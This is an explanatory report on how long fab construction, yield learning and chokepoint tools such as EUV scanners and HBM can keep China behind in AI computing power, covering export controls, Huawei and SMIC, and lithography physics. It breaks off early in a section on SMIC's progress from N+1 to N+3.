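# How long chip factories and chokepoint tools can keep a country behind in AI computing power

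## What does a country need to make its own AI chips?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. The best ones are made through a supply chain that spans the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and at several points only one to three companies can do the work. Since 2022 the US government has restricted China's purchases of the most capable chips and of the equipment for making them. China is trying to build its own supply chain.

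The time a country needs to make its own AI chips determines how long the compute gap lasts, which is the difference between the two countries in AI computing power. Every factory, machine and component has a lead time, the time from the decision to build or develop it to its usable output. The troublesome ones are chokepoints, inputs that few suppliers can make and that a buyer cannot quickly replace, so a refusal to sell limits the buyer's whole output. The gap is currently wide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (on sale since 2022) with the same peak throughput. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, is equivalent to about half an H100.

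### From a design to a finished accelerator

A chip starts as code, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes how that code becomes a design a factory can use. Engineers first write a model of how signals and logical operations flow through the circuit. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns that model into logic gates, and the gates into a physical layout. A manufacturer uses the resulting file of shapes to make photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Three firms sell most EDA software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. The software also needs a "process design kit" from the factory that will make the chip, which specifies that factory's transistors. A layout drawn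 for one manufacturer's process therefore can't be used for another's without changes.

The layout goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, heat it, clean it and measure the result. They repeat these steps for dozens of layers. Chipmakers measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry, a company that makes chips other firms design. It makes Nvidia's accelerators.

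Lithography, the step that projects the pattern onto the wafer, largely determines how small a chip's features can be. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. The older method is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, whose advanced "immersion" type passes 193 nm light through water. DUV machines can still produce very fine layers by multipatterning, which builds one layer through several exposures or etching steps, but this takes longer and spoils more wafers. Manufacturers name each generation of process, or process node, by a length such as "7 nm", though this no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.

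A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. A die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, which is why Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large dies.

A logic die of this kind can process data far faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. A separate industry makes HBM in its own fabs, and Nvidia buys it from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Stacking the dies is also hard, because one bad die or joint can ruin a stack.

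The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory stacks closely enough for them to work as one chip. They usually sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors. A Blackwell package holds two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC also does this packaging, which it calls CoWoS. China has its own large packaging firms, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, after decades of doing assembly work for foreign chip companies.

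Production takes months even when nothing goes wrong. In its model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, so a memory line that opens in September adds no chips to that year's total.

A "Chinese" chip may also be less domestic than it seems. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, despite the export controls.

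### The Chinese firms

Nine companies come up again and again in accounts of China's effort.

| Firm | Main business | Foreign firms in the same business |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Foundry for logic chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Huawei | Design of Ascend AI chips and Kirin phone chips | Nvidia, Qualcomm |
| CXMT | Working memory (DRAM), now moving into HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| YMTC | Flash storage (NAND) | Samsung, SK Hynix, Kioxia |
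| XMC | Smaller memory maker and affiliate of YMTC, also starting on HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Naura | Etching, deposition and other fab tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| AMEC | Chiefly etching tools | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| SMEE | Lithography scanners | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| SiCarrier | A broad range of fab tools, developed in close contact with Huawei | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |

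Huawei does more than the table suggests. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe it and SMIC as indispensable to each other. Huawei needed a foundry after losing access to TSMC, and SMIC gained a research partner and one of its most important customers. In practice, Huawei also coordinates much of the domestic chain. Nvidia has never had to do this because it can order from suppliers that already lead their fields.

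YMTC matters because it already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, and Huawei wants the same technique for future processors. Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of stacked dies directly, without solder.

### What the export controls cut off

Most of the relevant machines and chips come from outside the United States, which limits what American law can reach. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that by 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship a $150 million EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. US officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale. They could require a US licence only if American components made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and an audit put the share below that. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, including with an intelligence report for the prime minister, and the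 Dutch licence expired unused. In June 2026, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, quoted the company as saying it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

The later rules rely on a stronger legal power, the foreign direct product rule. It extends American licensing to certain goods made abroad, including a chip from TSMC in Taiwan, if their makers used specified American technology, software or equipment. By default, officials refuse licences for most Chinese buyers of the listed items.

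The main steps up to 2024, with what each cut off:

- 30 June 2019: EUV scanners, when the Dutch licence lapsed without renewal.
- 15 August 2022: design software for gate-all-around transistors, the type that chips at 3 nm and below rely on (in force from 14 October 2022).
- 7 October 2022: advanced AI chips, tools for advanced fabs, and the help of US citizens and companies in running such fabs.
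- 1 September 2023: ASML's most advanced immersion DUV scanners, which from then on needed a Dutch licence.
- 17 October 2023: AI chips that had stayed under the 2022 limits, purchases through foreign subsidiaries, and more types of tool.
- 2 December 2024: HBM, another 24 types of tool, and sales to many Chinese toolmakers and fabs.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export licensing, came into force in stages. The tool controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on American personnel on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines the restricted fabs as those making logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM with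 a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nm or less, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. Fabs for older kinds of chip stayed largely outside these limits, so China could keep expanding that production with imported machines.

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a restricted AI chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The bureau dropped that criterion a year later in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) and added a limit on performance density to prevent workarounds. The package's chip rules took effect on 16 November 2023.

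The Dutch government introduced its own export controls alongside the American ones. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) says they cover the NXT:2000i scanner and its successors. A year later, the Dutch government also took over licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, from Washington, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The American and allied control lists still differ, and the MATCH Act, a US bill of April 2026, is meant to make allies align theirs.

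The export controls of December 2024 went furthest into the production chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) covers machines for etching, deposition, lithography, implantation, annealing, inspection and cleaning, which is nearly every step in the cycle a wafer repeats. The bureau also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need special licences. The legal text, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the memory and tool provisions.

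Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they expected the export control on it. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, and Huawei was still building accelerators from that stock in 2026. A shortage can therefore begin more than a year after the rule that causes it.

### Why the scarcest input sets the output

Suppose a company has enough good logic dies for 1,000 accelerators but only enough memory for 300. It can make 300 accelerators, and the other 700 sets of dies go unused until it gets more memory. A second logic fab would only add to the unused dies.

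The Ascend 950DT gives the example real proportions. It takes two logic dies and, in its 96-gigabyte version, four memory stacks, so 2,000 dies and 1,200 stacks make up the case just described:

$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{2000}{2}, \frac{1200}{4}\right) = 300$$

Packaging causes further losses. If 80% of packages work, the rate Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's recent production, 240 chips reach a customer. Each failed package wastes both good dies and good memory, so a poor packaging line uses up the scarce input faster.

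Companies can work around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by drawing on stockpiles, smuggling, or redesigning chips to need less of it, and Huawei appears to be doing all three. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 use stockpiled memory or HBM smuggled in 2025, and perhaps 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 are a variant, the 950PR, that probably uses slower memory instead of HBM, which CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei intends this variant for processing prompts, the stage of running a model where slow memory matters least. The exact mix is uncertain, and the smuggling figure is close to a guess because it rests on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. But the total matches the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of Huawei's plans, and it is far more than domestic HBM could support.

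The scarcest input also changes over time. If Chinese memory output grows as analysts expect, Huawei could try to pair more logic with each gigabyte, and SMIC's wafers might then run short instead. Even a good forecast for a single input therefore gives only the earliest year in which that input stops being the limit, not the year the compute gap ends.

### Three kinds of delay

Some shortages end once a manufacturer builds more production lines of a kind that already exists. CXMT knows how to make memory and has working lines, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to rise from 5,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. The delay is the time needed for construction, which more money can shorten up to a point if the manufacturer can get the tools.

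A fab can have all the machines it needs and still produce too few working chips. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50% for SMIC's 7 nm process, against 90% at TSMC. For dies of the same size, SMIC would have to process at least 1.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of good ones. This comparison is rough because yield depends heavily on the particular chip. Engineers need to process wafers in volume to find out what causes dies to fail and fix it. Huawei has allowed time for this in its plan to stack one layer of logic on another. It plans to use the technique in 2026 for phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions, and only in 2030 for Ascend chips.

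EUV lithography is a different problem because China has to invent a replacement for a machine that nobody will sell it. Shah and colleagues note that Chinese scientists had a prototype by late 2025, while Epoch AI thinks home-grown advanced scanners are unlikely before the 2030s. Predicted dates for inventions are the least reliable kind. Even after China has a working machine, a manufacturer would need time to build it in numbers, and the fabs would need time to learn to get good yields from it.

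SMIC has so far avoided waiting for that invention, whose timing it can't plan, by multipatterning with the DUV scanners it already owns. This approach requires more construction and more learning instead. Each extra exposure takes scanner time, so the same machines produce fewer wafers, and each extra step is another chance to ruin a wafer.

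## How long does it take to build a chip factory and reach usable yields?

A manufacturer with a working process and unrestricted access to tools needs roughly three to five years to get from an empty plot to a fab at full output. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach its planned output. Wei had a reason to stress the difficulty, since an analyst had just asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips. But TSMC's recent fabs have taken about that long, and some are taking longer.

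Developing a new process adds time. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14 (TSMC's 1.4 nm class), build the capacity and ramp up production. A Chinese foundry that can't copy a foreign process has to develop its own as well as build the fab.

### From permits to first wafers

Before construction starts, the company needs a site, a design and permits. The site must have little ground vibration, which disturbs the machines, and a steady supply of water and power, because the fab runs day and night. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites estimates that a modern fab uses about 19 million litres of water a day. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000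 homes. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, several chip factories stopped for weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million. Many of the chemicals and gases used in a fab need their own permits.

Permits and design take 14 to 20 months in the United States and 6 to 13 in Taiwan, according to Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. The figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

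Builders then put up the outer shell and fit out the cleanroom inside it, where filtered air keeps particles off the wafers. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and about 9,000 km of cabling, and its cleanroom can cover 40,000 square metres. Exyte puts construction at 24 months in the United States and Europe, 16 in Singapore and Malaysia, and 13 in Taiwan. Taiwanese crews work around the clock and have had a lot of practice. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz told an industry meeting that Taiwanese drawings omit half of what Western ones contain because the builders already know it, Semiconductor Digest reported.

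Most of the money goes on tools. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of that. The cleanroom holds around 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections to utilities and process supplies, so installers have to make and check about 100,000 in total. VerWey quotes ASML as saying that one of these tools, an EUV scanner, ships in 40 freight containers, which fill three cargo planes and 20 trucks.

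After installation, engineers qualify the line by adjusting each tool until its results are consistent, running test wafers through the whole sequence and checking the dies. Customers also have to qualify their own designs on the new line, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC's first Arizona fab ran its first engineering wafers in April 2024, according to Wei's remarks in Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. Volume production began in the fourth quarter, six to eight months later.

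### Why published building times differ

In VerWey's study of about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, the average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or a little over 22 months. Exyte's totals, which start earlier, with permits and design, are 38 months for the United States, 34 for Europe and about 20 for Taiwan. The table converts VerWey's days into months and splits Exyte's totals into their parts.

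| Region | Exyte: permits and design | Exyte: construction | Exyte: total | VerWey: construction start to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (VerWey: Americas) | 14–20 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Europe (VerWey: with Middle East) | 10–18 | 24 | 34 | 23 |
| Southeast Asia | 7–15 | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| China | – | – | – | 23 |
| South Korea | – | – | – | 20 |
| Japan | – | – | – | 19 |

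Exyte's totals use the low end of each range for permits and design, so they describe projects that get through this stage quickly.

Exyte's construction time for the United States matches VerWey's figure for the Americas, but this is partly coincidence. VerWey's averages go back to 1990, and the average construction time for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Exyte's time is six months shorter than the 2010s average. For Taiwan in the 2010s, the difference is eight months.

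Different end points probably explain much of this gap. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte's US figure runs until the fab can start making wafers. But Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* ends the Taiwanese average of 19 months at handover, when the builder passes the fab to its owner. If the other regional figures also end there, the missing six to eight months would be mostly tool installation and qualification. This is a rough inference, since the two samples contain different fabs.

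China builds quickly by any of these standards. VerWey found that its average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs rose from 75 to 95. For fabs with capacity for at least 100,000 wafer starts per month, China's average of 655 days was the shortest of any region. Blaschitz also ranked China close behind Taiwan in efficiency.

These averages are good evidence that Chinese crews can put up a fab in about two years, but much weaker evidence of how fast a Chinese company can equip one when it has to find substitutes for foreign tools. Foreign companies, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, own most of the large advanced fabs in the Chinese sample, and they brought processes they had already perfected at home. The sample also ends in 2020, before the United States restricted tools for advanced Chinese fabs in general.

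### TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC has recently built fabs in two countries where it had little experience of construction, and the dates show where the time went.

| Fab | Construction began | Milestone on the way | Volume production | Months from construction to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 1 (12 to 28 nm) | April 2022 | Building finished December 2023 | December 2024 | 32 |
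| Arizona 1 (4 nm class) | April 2021 | Engineering wafers April 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 42–44 |
| Arizona 2 (3 nm class) | By December 2022 | First tools due in late 2026 | Planned for second half of 2027 | At least 55 |
| Arizona 3 (2 nm class and beyond) | April 2025 | First tools due September 2027 | Planned by the end of the decade | Unknown |

TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, was built quickly. TSMC asked its construction partner, Kajima, to finish the building within two years, and Kajima took about 20 months. The fab makes image-sensor and car chips on older processes, which are easier to set up than leading-edge ones. Even so, mass production came a year after the building was finished, and that year was more than a third of the roughly 32 months from the start of construction. TSMC confirmed mass production on 27 December 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sets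 Key Milestone in Japan as Kumamoto Fab Begins Mass Production* (2024).

Kumamoto also took 13 months longer than the Japanese average in VerWey's study. That average includes many smaller and simpler fabs from the 1990s, so it is probably too short for a large modern fab.

TSMC had trouble installing the tools at its first Arizona fab. The company started construction in April 2021 and planned to produce chips in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that it couldn't find enough workers skilled enough to install advanced equipment, and RTTNews reported that production would slip to 2025. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train the local staff. The delay was shorter than Liu had feared, and high-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024.

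The second Arizona fab has a longer gap between completing the structure and moving in equipment. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and that 3 nm production would follow in 2026, but later pushed production back to 2027 or 2028. GeekRadar reports that TSMC completed the structure in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the date for moving in the first equipment, so the structure will have stood without production tools for at least nine months. Fitting out the cleanroom takes up some of that time, and TSMC also adjusts its schedules to demand, so late tool deliveries need not be the cause. But the completion of the structure clearly didn't determine when the fab would produce chips. If tools arrive in late 2026 and volume production starts in the second half of 2027, TSMC will have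 between seven and fourteen months to install and qualify the line.

Slow construction can still delay a fab. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in late April 2025 (Evertiq, 2025) and plans to move tools in 28 or 29 months later. Kajima finished the whole Kumamoto building in less time. Like TSMC, Intel and Samsung have run late in America. By February 2024, Intel had delayed its Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026 and Samsung had delayed its Texas fab to 2025, according to TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024).

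Late tool deliveries delayed a Chinese fab built by SMIC. In July 2020, SMIC agreed with a Beijing development zone to build the fab, now called SMIC Jingcheng, for chips of 28 nm and older types. In February 2023, four months after the first broad US tool controls, SMIC told investors that late deliveries of critical equipment would delay volume production by one or two quarters. Its target was then the second half of 2023, about three years after the agreement. The delay was short, but the fab was for older chips, which the controls mostly didn't cover. Waiting longer would not get a fab for advanced chips its tools if foreign suppliers were barred from shipping them.

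Because the building is the cheap part of a chip factory, a country can put up shells early and install tools when they become available. That saves perhaps a year or two later on. It also makes counts of new fab buildings a poor guide to future output, since some of them may not have tools yet.

Even TSMC can do little to shorten the wait by spending more. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it was already pressing builders and toolmakers for earlier dates. Yet in April Wei had said that supply would stay very tight, and he did not commit to a date when it would meet demand. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers and getting more wafers out of its existing lines. Such expansions can be much quicker than building a new fab, and VerWey's study does not cover them. SMIC can do the same with any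 suitable lines it already has, though each converted line will make fewer of its old chips.

Suppose a Chinese company approves a new fab in January 2027. If permits and design take six months, as in Taiwan's quickest projects, construction begins in July 2027. Production begins 22 months later, in May 2029, if the project matches China's average in the 2010s, or in March 2030 if it takes as long as Kumamoto. After one to two years of ramp-up, the fab reaches full output between spring 2030 and spring 2032. This timeline assumes that the tools arrive on time and that the company already has a working process.

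### Yield and die size

A tiny particle or a broken wire can ruin the die it lands on, and a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die is. The simplest model of yield assumes that such fatal defects fall on the wafer at random. If D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a die, then the average die has A × D of them. The share of dies that have none is the yield, Y:

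$$Y = e^{-A \times D}$$

Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres, to show what this means for AI chips. It assumes that 70% of these dies work. The defect density must then be

$$D = \frac{-\ln(0.70)}{1.37} \approx 0.26 \text{ per square centimetre}$$

or about one fatal defect for every four square centimetres of silicon. An 800 square millimetre die, close to the largest that a scanner can print, would have about two fatal defects on average. Only 12% of such dies would have none.

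The table applies the formula to four die sizes, at this defect density and at half of it. The percentages are calculated from Epoch AI's assumption rather than measured.

| Die | Area in mm² | Yield at D = 0.26 | Yield at D = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% | 84% |
| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 | 35% | 59% |
| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 | 18% | 42% |
| Near the size limit | 800 | 12% | 35% |

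Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, since the newer chip depends much more on SMIC's less mature process. At the same defect density, the smaller die doubles the yield. But it also leaves less room for circuits, because both chips use two logic dies and their total area falls from about 1,330 to 800 square millimetres.

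Two small dies are better than one large one because the manufacturer can test them before joining them, discard the bad ones and pair the good ones. Without this testing, splitting the die wouldn't improve the yield, since the chance that two particular 400 square millimetre dies both work is 35% of 35%, which is the same 12% as for the single large die.

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 88 dies of 800 square millimetres, ignoring waste around the edge, and 11 of them would work. The same wafer holds about 176 dies of half that size, of which about 62 would work, enough for 31 pairs. Pairing smaller dies therefore gives the manufacturer almost three times as many chips from the same silicon, before losses in packaging.

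The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number spread evenly. Designers also add spare circuits and sell chips with faulty blocks turned off. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the chip uses only 132. But random defects aren't the only cause of failure. If the process can't reliably print some pattern in the design, the same fault can appear on every die, however clean the fab is.

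A lower defect density helps large dies most. Halving it gives a fifth more working phone chips per wafer, but almost three times as many working 800 square millimetre dies. For a maker of very large AI dies, that adds nearly as much output as two more fabs of the same size. Much of China's possible growth in logic output could therefore come from factories it already has, if its engineers can find the defects.

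### How engineers raise yields

The work is repetitive. Engineers process a batch of wafers, test the dies and look for patterns in where and how they fail. They cut open some of the failed dies to find the physical fault, trace it to a tool, a material or a process step, and change something. Then they process another batch to see whether the change helped and whether it broke anything else.

A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab, because each of its dozens of layers needs its own round of steps. Engineers who wait for finished wafers before making the next change can complete only about four rounds of changes a year. To learn faster, they inspect wafers partway through, run some wafers through only a few steps, and try different changes on different batches at once. But a change to an early step can affect layers that the fab adds weeks later, so they eventually have to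 wait for the finished die.

As an invented example, suppose a fab starts with 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre and each full loop removes a fifth of those that remain. After two years and eight loops, the density is 0.044 and an 800 square millimetre die yields 71%. If extra processing steps lengthen the wafer's trip from three months to four, the engineers complete only six loops in the same two years, and the yield reaches 58%. Real learning is less regular and usually slows down as the easy faults disappear. Still, multipatterning adds processing steps, so it both creates more defects and slows the search for them.

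Processing more wafers also helps a foundry improve yields, because a fault that affects one die in a thousand is much easier to find in a million dies than in a few hundred. A foundry therefore needs customers who will buy a lot of chips while yields are still poor, and these have often been phone makers. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, a phone chip is already a viable product, while making a very large AI die wastes seven-eighths of the wafer. Several years of phone orders can pay for the yield improvements that later make the large dies affordable.

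Customers also have to learn the process. Wei said in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a chip designer needs two or three years to make full use of an advanced technology. Once the product has passed its tests, raising its output takes another one to two years. Some of this work can happen while the fab is being built if the foundry already has a line that can make test chips.

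### How long TSMC, Samsung and Intel took

A company can skip most of the learning by copying a production line that already works. Fortune (2024), citing someone who attended a webinar, reported that the president of TSMC's US division said the yield at its first Arizona fab was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, before the Arizona fab had reached volume production. TSMC said more modestly in its 2024 annual report that the yields were comparable with those in Taiwan, and in January 2026 Wei called the defect density "almost equal". These are all the company's own statements, and none includes an actual yield, but they all indicate that a new workforce in a new country matched the original fabs within months of the first engineering wafers.

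TSMC could do this because its engineers had spent years working on the same family of processes in Taiwan. They brought the recipes and knew most of the likely faults. A second SMIC fab can copy the first in the same way, so China's later fabs should reach their yields faster than its earliest one did, though they will also have any yield problems that the original hasn't solved.

New processes take TSMC much longer, even when things go well. In July 2026 a test memory on A14 had a yield close to 90%, but TSMC plans volume production only for 2028. It plans to start "risk production", in which customers accept wafers before the process is fully proven, in 2027. This caution makes sense given the yield formula, because the 256-megabit test memory covers only a few square millimetres, and most copies can work at a defect density that would ruin nearly every large die. TSMC's 2 nm process entered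 volume production in late 2025, three years after its 3 nm process, and Wei said the yield was good.

TSMC can keep up this pace because it develops several generations at once. A company that developed them one at a time would need five to seven years for each.

Samsung has had a harder time. It announced the start of 3 nm production in June 2022, about half a year before TSMC, using a new type of transistor that TSMC did not adopt until its 2 nm generation. But Korean newspapers reported poor yields on Samsung's own 3 nm phone processor, the Exynos 2500, and in early 2025 Samsung launched its main Galaxy S25 phones with Qualcomm processors made by TSMC instead. The Exynos 2500 did not reach a phone until that July, three years after the announcement. Samsung never published its yields, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay they caused. Still, a company with decades of experience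 and every tool it wanted needed years after starting production to make the process dependable.

Intel's 10 nm process is the best-known slow case, and the closest to China's situation. Intel first planned to sell these chips in 2016 but didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. In April 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that yields were improving more slowly than the company had expected, and he moved volume production from 2018 to 2019. Intel had designed the process before EUV scanners were ready for production and had tried to shrink its features unusually far in a single generation. Some layers needed four, five or even six patterning steps, and Krzanich blamed these for many of the defects. The yield problem delayed Intel by about three years, even though it was then the most experienced maker of advanced processors in the world and could buy any DUV scanner, etching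 tool or inspection machine on the market.

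## How far has SMIC got without EUV lithography?

Like Intel at 10 nm, SMIC needs lines finer than a DUV scanner can print in one exposure, but it can't buy EUV scanners as Intel later did. With DUV alone, SMIC has reached a transistor density slightly above that of N6, TSMC's 6 nm process, and about half that of N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay near the 5 nm class until at least the end of the decade.

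### The limit of a single exposure

Light spreads when it passes through a lens, so lines that are too close together blur into each other on the wafer. Engineers describe the spacing of lines by their pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The half-pitch is half of that, or the width of one line when lines and gaps are equal. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print is

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

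λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and a wider cone carries finer detail. The factor k₁ depends on everything else, including the illumination, the mask and the light-sensitive film. Engineers can lower k₁, but not below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure.

An immersion DUV scanner has a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.28, it can print

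$$0.28 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 40 \text{ nm}$$

A standard EUV scanner has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33. With a k₁ of 0.32, it can print

$$0.32 \times \frac{13.5}{0.33} \approx 13 \text{ nm}$$

EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the lines it prints are only about three times finer because EUV mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light than DUV lenses do.

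These half-pitches correspond to pitches of 80 nm and 26 nm. Even with k₁ at its floor of 0.25, a DUV scanner could not print a pitch below about 71 nm in one exposure. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes, and measured its layers. Several wiring layers in the middle of the chip had a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, which is at the practical limit for one exposure. The finest wires had a pitch of 32.5 nm, so SMIC must have made them by multipatterning.

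### How multipatterning works and what it costs

The most direct method is to print every second line, etch it, and then print the other lines in the gaps. But the second exposure has to land exactly halfway between the existing lines, or the gaps come out uneven. For its finest layers, SMIC appears to use self-aligned patterning instead, in which a thin film determines where the extra lines go. Double patterning of this kind works as follows:

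1. The scanner prints a row of temporary ridges, or mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool coats the ridges and the gaps between them with an even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the two sides of each ridge.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls of film remain where each ridge stood, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The walls act as a stencil while a further etch transfers their pattern to the layer below.
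6. The scanner prints one or more "cut" patterns, because the walls form long parallel lines and the circuit needs breaks in them.

In quadruple patterning, the walls from the first round serve as the ridges for a second. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses this method to make the Kirin 9030's fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The first ridges would start at a pitch of 128 nm, which is halved twice to get 32 nm. They think the 32.5 nm wires also need quadruple patterning.

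The film steps don't use the scanner, so much of the extra work falls on deposition, etching and cleaning tools, but the cuts need scanner exposures. As an invented example, suppose an EUV scanner could print a layer in one exposure, while DUV needs one exposure for the ridges and three for the cuts. A DUV scanner that makes 4,000 exposures a day would then finish that layer on only 1,000 wafers a day.

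Alignment gets harder as the lines get finer. A cut can be up to 20 nm off before it touches a neighbouring line when lines and gaps are each 40 nm wide, but only 8 nm off when they are 16 nm wide. That margin also has to cover errors in the size of the cut and in the lines. Small errors in the ridges or the film carry over into the finished wires. Ahmad and Wagner found that the widths of the Kirin 9030's finest wires alternated between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm, which is typical of quadruple patterning.

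Small losses of yield also add up. If each added step spoiled just 0.2% of the dies, 50 of them would spoil about 10%.

### From N+1 to N+3

By 2022, SMIC was shipping chips made with N+1, its first 7 nm-class process. The first such chip that outside analysts identified was a small bitcoin-mining processor, a relatively easy product for a fab with poor yields.

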